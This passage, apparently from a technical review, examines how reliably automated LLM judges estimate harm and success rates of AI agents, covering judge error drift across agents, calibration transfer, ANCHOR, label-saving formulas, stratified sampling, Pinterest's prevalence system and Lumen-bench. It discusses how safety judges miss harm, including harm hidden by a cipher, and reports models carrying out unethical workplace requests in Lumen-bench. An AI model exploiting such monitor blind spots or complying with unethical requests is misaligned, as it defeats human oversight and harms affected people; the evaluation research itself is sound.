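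The judges accepted failed patches more often when they came from better agents. GPT-6 Sol accepted from 2% to 69% of an agent's failed patches, depending on the agent, and the other two judges' rates varied even more. Some of that variation could arise because agents fail on different issues, so Jiapeng Li also compared failed patches for the same issue. The judges accepted those from the more successful half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the other half. A follow-up with eight versions of another coding agent, OpenHands, found the same pattern on the same issues.

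Accepting a failed patch is an error similar to passing a harmful output. If harm follows the same pattern, a judge tested on an older model will miss a larger share of the harmful outputs from a more capable one. None of these experiments tests that directly, and a bug that fools the judge may have little in common with an evasion of a safety rule that does.

The tests are also an imperfect standard. Jiapeng Li had another model, GPT-5.5, review some of the patches without seeing the test results or the judges' verdicts. It disputed 23% of the failures that most of the judges had accepted, so some of the judges' apparent mistakes may be due to faulty tests. But it disputed such failures about as often for weak agents as for strong ones, so faulty tests probably don't explain the trend.

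The results also include some evidence of stability:

- Claude Opus 5.5 graded 7,648 of the patches before its provider stopped returning verdicts. Reusing its old error rates raised the average error only from 3.5 to 5.2 points.
- In a randomized experiment, Jiapeng Li showed the judges the agent's own closing message along with the patch. On average, this changed how often each judge accepted failed patches by less than 1.5 points.
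- When the three judges graded 100 of the patches again, they repeated between 86% and 91% of their verdicts. The remaining changes show that a judge's errors are only roughly fixed even on identical outputs.

Some teams check a judge by having it regularly regrade a fixed set of labelled outputs. This can reveal a change in the judge, but not new mistakes on a new agent's outputs, because those outputs are not in the set.

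### Web agents and customer service

Jiapeng Li repeated the test on AgentRewardBench, a collection of 1,106 web-browsing sessions by four agents. Experts labelled the sessions as successes or failures, and 15 automated judges also gave verdicts. Correcting one agent's results with a judge's error rates on another agent raised the average error in comparisons from 4.3 to 6.7 points. For simulated judges whose errors did not depend on the agent, the correction reduced the error on average.

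All 15 judges accepted failures by the strongest agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, more often than other agents' failures on the same tasks, by 5 percentage points on average. They accepted failures by the weakest, Llama 3.3 70B, 6.7 points less often. This is the same direction as for coding agents, but four agents are too few to establish a trend, and two experts who labelled the same session agreed only 89% of the time.

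Judges were more likely to accept a failed attempt at a web task if other agents had completed the same task, but in the coding data they were less likely to. They accepted failures 38 to 48 points less often on issues that all the other agents had solved than on issues that none had solved. An evaluator who used the web results to predict a judge's errors on code would have adjusted in the wrong direction.

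A third dataset, τ-bench, shows how a difference in agents' habits can mislead a judge. In its simulated customer-service conversations, an agent succeeds if the company's database ends up in the right state. On retail tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's success rate was 9 points higher than GPT-4o's, but GPT-6 Sol's verdicts put GPT-4o 17.8 points ahead, with a confidence interval well away from zero.

The written policy said that an agent should not use a tool and reply to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule in every conversation, while GPT-4o broke it in fewer than half of its successful retail conversations. The judge was told to check whether the agent had followed the policy, and it cited this rule in 32% of its rejections of Claude's successful conversations. The database check did not test for it. In a safety evaluation, a rubric stricter than the experts' standard could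 similarly lead a judge to penalize one model for a harmless habit that another model lacks.

In *GAUGE*, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) studied a newer version of this benchmark with 25 agents from six providers and about 3,700 conversations. One language model played the customer, and others rated each conversation from 1 to 7. The true labels again came mainly from automatic checks on whether the task had succeeded.

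The ratings ranked the agents well. The main judge's ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with the true one, and the other three judges' correlations were between 0.84 and 0.94. The main judge ranked the worse of two agents higher less than 1% of the time when their success rates differed by at least 10 points, but 31% of the time when the gap was smaller. Averaging all four judges didn't help, because they tended to get the same pairs wrong.

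Bodhwani and colleagues also report that recalibration did not carry over, though they tested two other repairs rather than a calibration curve. One combined the judges. The other gave different weights to different types of simulated customer, which raised the correlation with the true ranking from 0.71 to 0.80 on the data used to fit the weights. On customer types left out of the fit, the correlation fell to 0.68.

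Their data on success at each rating are closer to a test of the curve. Across the 25 agents, the success rate almost always rose with the rating. In a second set, made by handicapping one agent, conversations rated 4 or 5 succeeded less often than those rated 3. Those two groups contained only 54 and 60 conversations, so the reversal could be chance.

### Evidence that calibration can carry over

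The most direct evidence for reuse comes from the same web sessions that Jiapeng Li analysed. In *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, Huang (2026) used 1,302 AgentRewardBench sessions and two automated graders, GPT-4o-mini and a set of programmed checks. Huang fitted a model on three agents to predict the expert label from the grader's verdict and the task's source, then used it to predict the labels for the fourth agent.

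Calibration improved the predictions for every agent and both graders. Compared with the raw verdicts, it reduced the Brier loss by an average of 0.037 for the programmed checks and 0.052 for GPT-4o-mini, and both confidence intervals excluded zero. The Brier loss is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so a fully confident prediction scores 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong.

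This comparison favors calibration, however, because it treats a raw verdict as completely certain. Suppose 70% of the sessions a judge accepts are successes for the first three agents, but only 60% for the fourth. For the fourth agent, treating every accepted session as a success gives a loss of 0.40, predicting 70% gives 0.25, and predicting the correct 60% gives 0.24. Calibration removes nearly all the avoidable loss, yet the estimated success rate among accepted sessions is still 10 points too high. Huang also points out that the agents attempted the same tasks, and that using the calibration for new agents or tasks would require a separate check.

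Landesberg and Narayan's audits are a stronger test because they measure the average error itself, though for quality rather than harm. Their curve passed these audits for three of four new systems.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges*, make a more limited assumption. Their method, ANCHOR, estimates how people would rank a new model when only automated judges have compared its answers with those of older models. It gives each model a score θ, and the probability that people prefer model i to model j is σ(θᵢ − θⱼ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). For a judge, the probability is

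σ( c × (θᵢ − θⱼ) + h ),

where c is how strongly the judge responds to differences that people care about, and h is its bias towards recorded features such as length. Older models, which both people and judges have compared, supply c and the rule for calculating h.

Suppose people would prefer a new model to an old one 73% of the time, a score difference of 1. A judge with c = 0.5 and no bias would halve that difference and prefer the new model 62% of the time. If the new model also wrote longer answers, and the judge's bias toward length added 0.5 to the difference, the judge would prefer the new model 73% of the time. ANCHOR subtracts the 0.5 from the judge's score difference, divides by c, and recovers the difference of 1.

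The method can therefore handle a new model that writes longer answers than the old ones did, as long as the judge treats length in the same way and the old data include answers of similar length. But it cannot correct for a feature that nobody recorded. If some other feature of the new model's style added 0.2, ANCHOR would divide that by 0.5 as well. The estimated difference would be 1.4, which corresponds to people preferring the new model 80% of the time.

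In tests on Chatbot Arena data, ANCHOR estimated the new model's score and rank more accurately than the competing methods. In one set of simulations, its typical error was 0.095, compared with 0.177 for a method that had 150 human comparisons involving the new model. The simulated judges followed ANCHOR's assumptions, so the simulations show how much the method gains when those assumptions are true. The Chatbot Arena result is better evidence that the assumptions are accurate enough to be useful. But Zhou and colleagues were predicting human preferences, so their results don't show how well ANCHOR would estimate harm rates.

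### Which relation held better

Most of these experiments tested only one of the two relations. Jiapeng Li reused the distribution of scores given the label and found that it changed. Huang reused the probability of a label given the verdict (the calibration curve) and found that doing so helped. Both analysed AgentRewardBench, but Jiapeng Li measured errors in the difference between agents and Huang measured the loss on single sessions, so their results don't show which relation is more stable.

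The error rates are known for both the original and rewritten responses, which allows a direct comparison. The table shows the estimated harm rate each assumption would give for the stories if the evaluator had labels only for the originals. The true harm rate is 50%.

| Judge | Same scores given label (Rogan–Gladen) | Same label given score (calibration curve) |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 26% | 39% |
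| ShieldGemma | 18% | 44% |
| WildGuard | 41% | 43% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 55% | 53% |

The curve gives the closer estimate for all four judges, but the experiment favours it, because the originals and the stories have the same harm rate (50%) and a curve pulls its estimate towards the rate in the labelled set. Here it would give the correct rate even for a judge that graded at random. In a pool of stories with 1% harm, the curve for the HarmBench classifier would estimate 23% and Rogan–Gladen would estimate −11%, so both would be useless.

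An experiment in GAUGE suggests the opposite. Bodhwani and colleagues replaced the model that played the customer and kept the agents, tasks and judge the same, with 216 conversations in each condition. The success rate fell from 32% to 21%. Among conversations that the judge rated 5 or higher, the share that had failed rose from 43.6% to 66.7%. An evaluator who assumed that this share would stay the same would have predicted 43.6%. If the judge had continued to give high ratings to the same shares of successes and failures, Bayes' rule would predict about 58%. This is closer to the observed 66.7%, and with so few conversations the remaining gap could be chance.

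In both experiments, the better assumption was the one that suited the change in the true harm rate. Assuming a stable curve worked better after the rewriting, which did not change the true rate, while assuming stable error rates worked better for the new customer, where the true rate was lower. Neither result shows that one relation is generally more stable, and an evaluator with a new pool does not know how much the harm rate has changed.

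### A decisive test with harm labels

A better experiment would use two pools with clearly different harm rates and have experts label random samples from both. The experts would follow the same protocol for both pools, without knowing which model wrote each output. They would also have to label outputs that the judge had passed, which *A Coin Flip for Safety* left out.

Suppose the judge from the running example, with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, grades a first pool with 5% harm and a second with 20%. In the first pool, 49% of flagged outputs are harmful. In the second, that share will rise to 82% if the judge's error rates stay the same, but remain at 49% if its calibration curve stays the same. Fifty labels on flagged outputs from the second pool would usually distinguish these cases, with about 41 harmful outputs expected in the first case and 24 in the second.

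The real result could easily match neither, so the experiment should also measure how far each relation moved. In the second pool, 200 labels on flagged outputs and 1,000 on passed ones would measure specificity to within about 1.5 points and sensitivity to within about 4. In the first pool, where missed harm is rarer, the same numbers of labels would measure sensitivity only to within about 8 points.

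The researchers could then use the labels from each pool to estimate the harm rate in the other, once with the Rogan–Gladen correction and once with a calibration curve, and compare the estimates with the random samples. Evaluators care about the error in the estimated harm rate, and neither a better ranking nor a lower Brier loss guarantees that this error is small. Repeating the experiment with a new model, then a new attack, then a new language would show which changes leave the estimates accurate.

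Such a test would still struggle to measure sensitivity at the harm rates found in ordinary traffic. At 1% harm, only about one in a thousand outputs that the running judge passes is harmful, so 1,000 labels on passed outputs would find about one missed case. Specificity is much easier to measure, because nearly every output is harmless and the judge's flagged rate is already known. With 200 labels on flagged outputs, the evaluator could measure it to within about 0.3 percentage points. Specificity also matters more than sensitivity when harm is rare.

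## How many human labels a judge saves when harm is rare

Claims about how much a judge can cut human labelling range from a severalfold reduction to very little. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives an example in which 65 human reviews combined with 2,000 judge scores produce an estimate as precise as 200 human reviews alone. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that under conditions common in tests of new models, a judge can save at most half of the labels. Both results follow from the same formula but assume different correlations between judge scores and human labels. When harm is rare, the correlation is usually low, so the formula gives a small saving. Evaluators can save much more by using the scores to choose which outputs experts read.

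### The saving from a tuned estimator

With m random labels, human labels alone have variance Var(Y) / m. If the pool is very large, the tuned estimator PPI++ with its best weight reduces this to Var(Y) × (1 − ρ²) / m, where ρ is the correlation between score and label. Each label used with the judge is therefore worth

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels used without it. Dorner and colleagues prove that, for yes-or-no labels and flags, no unbiased estimator can do better from a random sample of labels. In Kim's example, the squared correlation is 0.70, so each label is worth up to 3.3, and at least 60 reviews are needed to match 200 however many outputs the judge scores.

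For a judge that flags or passes outputs,

ρ² = θ(1 − θ) × (Se + Sp − 1)² / [ p(1 − p) ].

The table applies this to the judge in the running example.

| Harm rate | Judge agrees with experts on | Squared correlation | Each label is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.5% | 0.72 | 3.6 |
| 10% | 94.5% | 0.56 | 2.3 |
| 5% | 94.8% | 0.41 | 1.7 |
| 1% | 95.0% | 0.13 | 1.15 |
| 0.1% | 95.0% | 0.015 | 1.02 |

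As harm becomes rarer, the judge agrees with the experts slightly more often but saves far fewer labels, because nearly all the agreement is on harmless outputs. Dorner and colleagues show that even a judge with high agreement and no average bias may save no labels. For example, if 1% of outputs are harmful, a judge that flags a random 1% gets the overall rate right and agrees with the experts on 98% of outputs, but its flags give no information about which outputs are harmful.

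When harm is rare, the squared correlation between the judge's grades and the human labels is roughly the judge's sensitivity multiplied by the share of its flags that are correct. For the judge in the running example at 1% harm, this gives 0.90 × 0.154 = 0.14, close to the exact value of 0.13. To reach Kim's squared correlation of 0.70 at the same harm rate, a judge with 90% sensitivity would need a specificity of about 99.7%.

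The *Case Study* in the documentation for GLIDE, a Python package for these estimators, uses real safety labels from R-Judge. Experts labelled 52.5% of R-Judge's 568 AI agent trajectories unsafe, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged 65.5%. Claude's verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with the experts' labels, so the formula predicts that each human label is worth 1.5 labels used without the judge. The best of the three methods tested, which also sampled by type of application, made 100 labels worth about 157.

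These figures imply that the judge had 92% sensitivity and 64% specificity. With the same error rates and a harm rate of 1%, the formula gives only 1.01, so the judge would save almost no human labels.

### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner and colleagues define a model's score as the share of its outputs that are correct or safe. They prove that ρ² is at most one half if the judge agrees with the experts at least half the time, but at a rate no higher than the model's score. Each human label combined with the judge's grades is then worth at most two human labels alone. For a harm rate, the upper limit on agreement means that the judge makes mistakes at least as often as the model produces harm.

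The judge's mistakes are its false flags plus the harmful outputs it misses, and the total number of harmful outputs is those it catches plus those it misses. If the judge makes at least as many mistakes as there are harmful outputs, it must therefore raise at least as many false flags as correct ones. At most half of its flags are then correct, which limits the squared correlation to about one half when harm is rare.

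The theorem was meant for new models that are better at a task than their judge. A safety evaluation can meet the same condition just because the model is rarely harmful. The judge in the running example makes mistakes on about 5% of outputs, so the limit applies whenever the harm rate is below about 5.3%. A judge that makes mistakes half as often as the model produces harm could make each human label worth up to four labels used without a judge.

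In experiments on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, the saving from yes-or-no verdicts stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where experts compared chatbot answers, the saving with GPT-4 as judge was always below two. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts increased the saving, but it stayed below two when the judge and the evaluated model were about equally capable. These models are from 2024 or earlier, and although the theorem still holds for newer judges, their savings can exceed a factor of two if they make fewer mistakes.

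The proof also assumes that every output is equally likely to be labelled, so an evaluator can avoid the limit by labelling some kinds of output at a higher rate than others.

### Choosing which outputs to label

Suppose the evaluator divides the pool into groups, labels a random sample from each and weights the results by group size, as in the earlier chemistry example. Let W_k be group k's share of the pool and σ_k the standard deviation of its labels. For a total of m labels, the estimate's variance is smallest when the number of labels in each group is proportional to W_k × σ_k. Statisticians call this *Neyman allocation*, and it gives a variance of (Σ W_k σ_k)² / m.

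In the running example with 1% harm, the natural groups are the outputs that the judge flags and those it passes.

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of pool | 5.85% | 94.15% |
| Harm rate | 15.4% | 0.11% |
| Standard deviation of the labels | 0.361 | 0.033 |
| Share × standard deviation | 0.021 | 0.031 |
| Best split of 500 labels | 204 | 296 |

The last two columns add up to 0.052 on the fourth line, which gives a variance of 0.0027 / m, compared with 0.0099 / m for random labels. Each label is therefore worth about 3.7 random labels, and 500 labels give a standard error of 0.23 percentage points instead of 0.44.

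The next table shows other ways to split the 500 labels. The first row is proportional to group size.

| Labels on flagged outputs | Labels on passed outputs | Harmful outputs found, on average | Each label is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 471 | 5 | 1.15 |
| 100 | 400 | 16 | 2.9 |
| 204 | 296 | 32 | 3.7 |
| 250 | 250 | 39 | 3.6 |
| 400 | 100 | 62 | 1.9 |
| 475 | 25 | 73 | 0.5 |

A proportional split does exactly as well as PPI++ with random labels, because both use the flag only to correct for too many or too few flagged outputs in the sample. The rest of the gain comes from moving labels to the flagged group. The evaluator doesn't need to know the harm rates exactly, since an equal split is almost as good as the best one. But the split that finds the most harm gives a less precise estimate than random labelling, so the number of harmful outputs found is a poor measure of precision.

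The gain depends heavily on how much harm the judge misses. If its sensitivity were 70% instead of 90%, each label would be worth at most 1.9 labels chosen without the judge. If it missed nothing, each could be worth about 20. Lowering specificity from 95% to 90% would matter less, reducing the value from 3.7 to 2.8. By contrast, when harm is rare, mistakes about specificity affect the Rogan–Gladen correction much more than mistakes about sensitivity.

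### Why experts must still read passed outputs

If an evaluator spent all 500 labels on flagged outputs, the estimate would leave out the harm that the judge passed, which here is 0.1% of the pool. The estimate would be about 0.9%, with a standard error of only 0.09 points. If a cipher like the one in the earlier example hid another 1,000 harmful outputs from the judge, the true harm rate would be 2%, but the estimate would still be 0.9%. A sample of 296 passed outputs would then contain three or four harmful ones on average, with only a 3% chance of containing none.

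Each label on a passed output has a large effect on the estimate because, with the best split, it represents 318 outputs, while a label on a flagged output represents 29. In the original pool, experts would typically find 31 harmful outputs among the 204 flagged ones they label. They would have a 73% chance of finding none among the 296 passed ones they label, which would give an estimate of 0.89%. Finding one would raise it to 1.21%, and finding two to 1.53%.

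The most likely result is that humans find no harmful outputs in the sample they label from those the judge passed, and the usual confidence interval handles this badly. The sample's estimated standard deviation is then zero, so the formula treats the harm rate among passed outputs as exactly zero. The interval runs from 0.6% to 1.2%, as if we knew the judge missed nothing. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the labels, has the same problem because every resample contains only harmless outputs.

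Exact binomial limits avoid this. Even if none of 296 passed outputs is found harmful, about 1% of all passed outputs could still be. Combining exact limits for the two groups gives an interval of roughly 0.6% to 2.1% for the pool. If 500 random labels included five harmful outputs, the exact interval would be 0.3% to 2.3%. The better split reduces the variance by a factor of 3.7 but hardly lowers the upper limit, which is often what matters in a safety decision.

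If experts find no harm in either group, the split does worse than random sampling. With 95% confidence, the 500 split labels rule out only harm rates above 0.95%, while 500 random labels would rule out rates above 0.6%. An evaluator who expects very little harm and wants to show that the rate is below a limit should divide the labels roughly in proportion to the size of each group.

### Evidence on sampling by score

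Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, measured how much of the gain comes from choosing which outputs to label and how much from correcting the estimate afterwards. They used three datasets of human preferences and 19 question-answering systems whose answers people had checked against the cited evidence. They divided the outputs into ten bins by automatic score, usually used human labels for a quarter of them, and compared the estimates with the result from using all the human labels.

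Sampling from the bins in proportion to their size already worked well. Without the bins, the mean squared error was 7% to 62% higher on the preference data and almost three times as high for one question-answering system. Adding the best possible linear correction to the bins reduced the error by only another 1% to 5%. Binning and correction mostly use the same information, as they do in the running example.

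Unequal splits had much larger effects, both good and bad. Liu and colleagues used the automatic scores to predict which bins would have the most varied human labels, and based the split on those predictions. Compared with a proportional split, this lowered the error for 13 of the 19 systems, with changes in error ranging from a 50% reduction to a 72% increase.

In the best case, all the answers within each of the five lowest-scoring bins had the same human label, so moving labels elsewhere didn't make the estimate worse. In the worst case, the scores in the top bin were close to 1, which implied that almost every answer was supported, so the rule cut that bin from 25 labels to five. In fact, 23% of its answers were unsupported. An evaluator who trusts a judge's passes too much would also label too few of them.

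Liu and colleagues recommend starting with a proportional split. This is sensible for their data, where both outcomes were common and the best possible split often did little better. When harm is rare, a proportional split misses most of the available gain. For a precise estimate, an equal split between flagged and passed outputs is a better starting point because it does well in the running example and assigns many labels to outputs the judge passed.

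An evaluator can also label a small pilot sample and use the results to decide how to split the remaining labels among the bins. Averaging this split with the one based on scores lowered the error for 17 of the 19 systems, compared with using the scores alone. But 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 88% to 94% of the time. The pilot labels affected how many more labels each bin received, and therefore their own weight in the final average, which can bias the estimate.

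Using more bins can increase the error. With 100 labels on one preference dataset, ten bins per task type left 30 of the 40 bins with only two labels each and gave a higher error than five bins per type.

*Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix, 2026) derives the exact variance of the estimate when an evaluator samples by group and also corrects the judge's average. The best number of labels for each group depends on how much the judge's error, Y − S, varies within that group. Grouping helps most when the average error differs between groups, for example if a judge is accurate on short outputs but too harsh on long ones. If the groups are the flagged and passed outputs, S is constant within each, so the best split of labels is the same as before.

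Kim reports much smaller gains from unequal sampling. In examples with two groups of outputs, this sampling reduced the number of human reviews by up to 12.9% when the judge was much more accurate on one group, and by barely 2% when the difference in accuracy was moderate. Kim assumes that the human ratings vary equally in both groups, so the standard deviations that determine how the reviews are split between groups differ by at most a factor of about two, compared with a factor of 11 in the running example.

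### Comparing two models on the same tasks

Developers often want to know whether a new version of a model is better than the old one. They can run both on the same tasks, have experts label both outputs, and estimate the average difference between the two labels. The judge helps only if the difference between its scores predicts the difference between the experts' labels.

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* shows why this saving is usually smaller than for a single rate. Let r be the correlation between the two versions' true outcomes across tasks, and r_e the correlation between the judge's errors on them. If the judge has the same error rates on both versions and the variances are equal, then

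(paired saving − 1) = (single-rate saving − 1) × (1 − r) / (1 − r_e).

Two versions tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, so r is high and the true difference is zero on most tasks. This leaves less for the judge to predict, so it saves fewer human labels. The reduction is smaller if the judge tends to make the same mistake on both versions, because those mistakes cancel in the difference.

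For the coding agents, r averaged about 0.6. With ideal tuning, the judge made each human label worth 1.13 labels for estimating a single success rate and 1.08 for a paired comparison. With 80 labelled tasks, PPI++ narrowed the average 95% interval by about 5%, from 14.9 points without the judge to 14.2. Untuned PPI widened it to 19.8 points. Averaging three judges' verdicts raised the value of each label only to 1.15.

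Using the same tasks for both versions saved far more labels than the judge did. If the two versions' labels on the same task have a correlation of 0.6, each label is as informative as 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 labels from separate tasks for each version.

The judges were more useful on the web-browsing sessions, where each human label was worth 1.64 labels without a judge for estimating a single rate and 1.30 for a paired comparison. On the customer-service conversations, each label was worth only 1.04 to 1.07 for a paired comparison. Oversampling tasks on which the judge gave the two versions different verdicts did not beat PPI++ on either the coding or the web tasks. On the coding tasks, the interval was 15.0 points wide. The judges' verdicts on those tasks were only weakly related to the true differences, so they were a poor guide to which tasks to label.

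### Measuring rare violations at Pinterest

Pinterest uses unequal sampling every day to estimate what share of content views go to posts that break its rules. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe the system. In its standard form, a post with C views and a risk score s gets a sampling weight of

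C × (s + ε),

where ε is a small positive constant. Posts with more views and higher scores are more likely to enter the sample, but ε gives even those with a score of zero some chance. The estimate then weights each sampled post by the inverse of its selection probability.

Compared with sampling by views alone, this increased the share of violating posts in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 in three policy areas. These factors don't measure how many labels the method saved. In the running example, the best split finds about six times as much harm as random labelling, but each label is worth only 3.7 random ones. The most extreme split finds almost 15 times as much harm, but each label is worth only half a random one. Dobi and colleagues therefore also track the effective sample size, which falls when a few posts have very large weights. They warn that such posts can noticeably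 move the daily estimate when violations are rare.

The daily samples contain 10,000 to 100,000 posts, which are labelled by a language model rather than by people. Experts check the model's accuracy on a reference set and on a random part of the daily sample. Reweighting removes the bias from unequal sampling but doesn't correct the model's labelling errors. Dobi and colleagues describe the Rogan–Gladen correction as an option but prefer to publish the uncorrected estimate and monitor the model's error rates.

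Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use the same kind of reweighting when generating outputs. They modify a model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, then weight each answer by how probable it was under the original model. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer generated answers to estimate the chance of a harmful answer, including chances of around 1 in 10,000. The method saves computing but not human labels, because an automated judge decides which answers are harmful.

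### Reweighting a small labelled set in Lumen-bench

*Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 30 language models would use workplace software to carry out unethical requests in five languages. The judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, sorted 16,822 responses containing substantive actions into four categories. It put 94.8% of them in the two categories where the model carried out the harmful request, either willingly or while objecting. The other two categories were for responses in which the model used the software to report or refuse the request, and responses in which its intention was unclear.

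One of the researchers labelled 83 responses without knowing which model wrote them. Weighting the labels by the size of each judge category gave a harmful share of 82.5%, with a 95% interval from 69% to 93%. The judge's figure was above that interval.

The interval is wide because too few of the labels came from the largest category. The judge had classed about 86% of responses as willing compliance, but only 24 of the 83 labels came from that category, so each one counted for 3.6 percentage points. The researcher considered three of the 24 harmless, which lowered the estimate by almost 11 points.

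This split was worse than random sampling for estimating the overall harmful share. Its standard error was about 5.9 points, while 83 random labels would have given about 4.2. Neyman allocation would have put about 73 labels in the largest category and reduced the standard error to about 3.5. The actual split was better suited to checking the judge's accuracy in each category, including the small ones.

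The interval also leaves out some of the uncertainty. The judge classed 25 of the labelled responses as reporting or refusing, and none of them was harmful, so the bootstrap treated the harm rate in that category as exactly zero. This has little effect here because the category makes up only about 4% of the responses. A more serious problem is that all 83 labelled responses were in Portuguese. Applying the result to all five languages assumes that each judge category contains the same share of harmful responses in every language. Bonás and colleagues had no human labels in Hindi or Mandarin to check this.
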